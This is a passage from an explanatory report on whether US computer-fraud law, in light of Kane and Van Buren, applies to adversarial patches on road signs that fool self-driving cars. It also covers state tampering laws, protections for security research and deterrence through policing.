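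They find the opposing argument about equally strong. The founder doesn't bypass any security measure, and calling a change in the car's surroundings a transmission is a stretch. The car's camera is supposed to take in whatever is on the road, so any damage to the detector is arguably not "without authorization". In *United States v. Kane*, a gambler found that pressing a poker machine's buttons in a certain order made it pay out. The court declined to treat this as hacking because he had not circumvented any security.

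Calo and colleagues also worry that a broad reading of the Act would have no clear limit. Someone who wears make-up to confuse a facial recognition camera feeds false information to a computer in much the same way as someone who alters a sign to fool a car. Physical harm does not clearly distinguish the two cases, because a fooled car may not hurt anyone. The Act also punishes attempts, which raises the odd question of whether a person who defaces a sign attempts to attack every passing car, including those driven by humans.

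A later Supreme Court decision, *Van Buren v. United States* (2021), probably weakens the case for applying the Act. The court limited one of the Act's main offences to people who obtain information from parts of a computer that are off limits to them. Someone who puts up a patch does not enter any part of the car's computer. The decision did not concern the offence of causing damage, but the court described damage under the Act as technological harm, such as corrupted files, and a patch corrupts no files. Speakers in a 2021 conference talk listed on InfoconDB expected the ruling to clarify the legal risks of testing commercial machine-learning systems. SC World, which gives tape on a stop sign as an example of an attack, describes the Act as requiring either a breached technological barrier or damage.

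No court appears to have decided whether a patched sign falls under the Act. Prosecutors may never need such a ruling, because state laws already prohibit tampering with signs. California, for example, bans attaching any material to an official traffic control device without lawful authority. Such a rule applies regardless of the argument about computers, but it does not cover a poster on a private wall.

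The uncertainty matters more to researchers, because the Act has no exception for security research and companies as well as prosecutors can bring cases under it. Calo and colleagues recommend adding an exception. In 2022 the US Justice Department told federal prosecutors not to charge people for good-faith security research, but companies can still sue. Calo and colleagues also suggest that the Federal Trade Commission, the consumer protection regulator, could act against companies whose products are too easy to trick. This would put some of the legal pressure on manufacturers, who can protect vehicles before anyone puts up a patch.

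### What an arrest can prevent

If police catch someone putting up a patch, they can arrest the person and have the sign cleaned so that no vehicle encounters the patch afterwards. If they identify the person only later, they can still seize spare prints, equipment and computer files before the person uses them elsewhere. The files may also help manufacturers find out which models the pattern fools.

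Deterrence depends on the chance of getting caught as well as the sentence. If one attacker in 100 goes to prison for 14 years, the average sentence per attacker is about seven weeks. Imprisoning two in 100 would raise that average as much as doubling the sentence would. Operators could therefore strengthen deterrence by monitoring signs better, provided they report suspicious failures while footage of the person responsible still exists.

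Britain's 2024 Act would also let statutory inspectors demand vehicle data after an incident and order people not to disturb evidence. It would let police seize an automated vehicle to prevent further infractions, or signal one electronically to stop. These powers were not in force in June 2026 either. Unlike an arrest alone, the electronic signal could protect a vehicle already approaching a patch, but only if an officer knew about the patch and could reach the vehicle in time.
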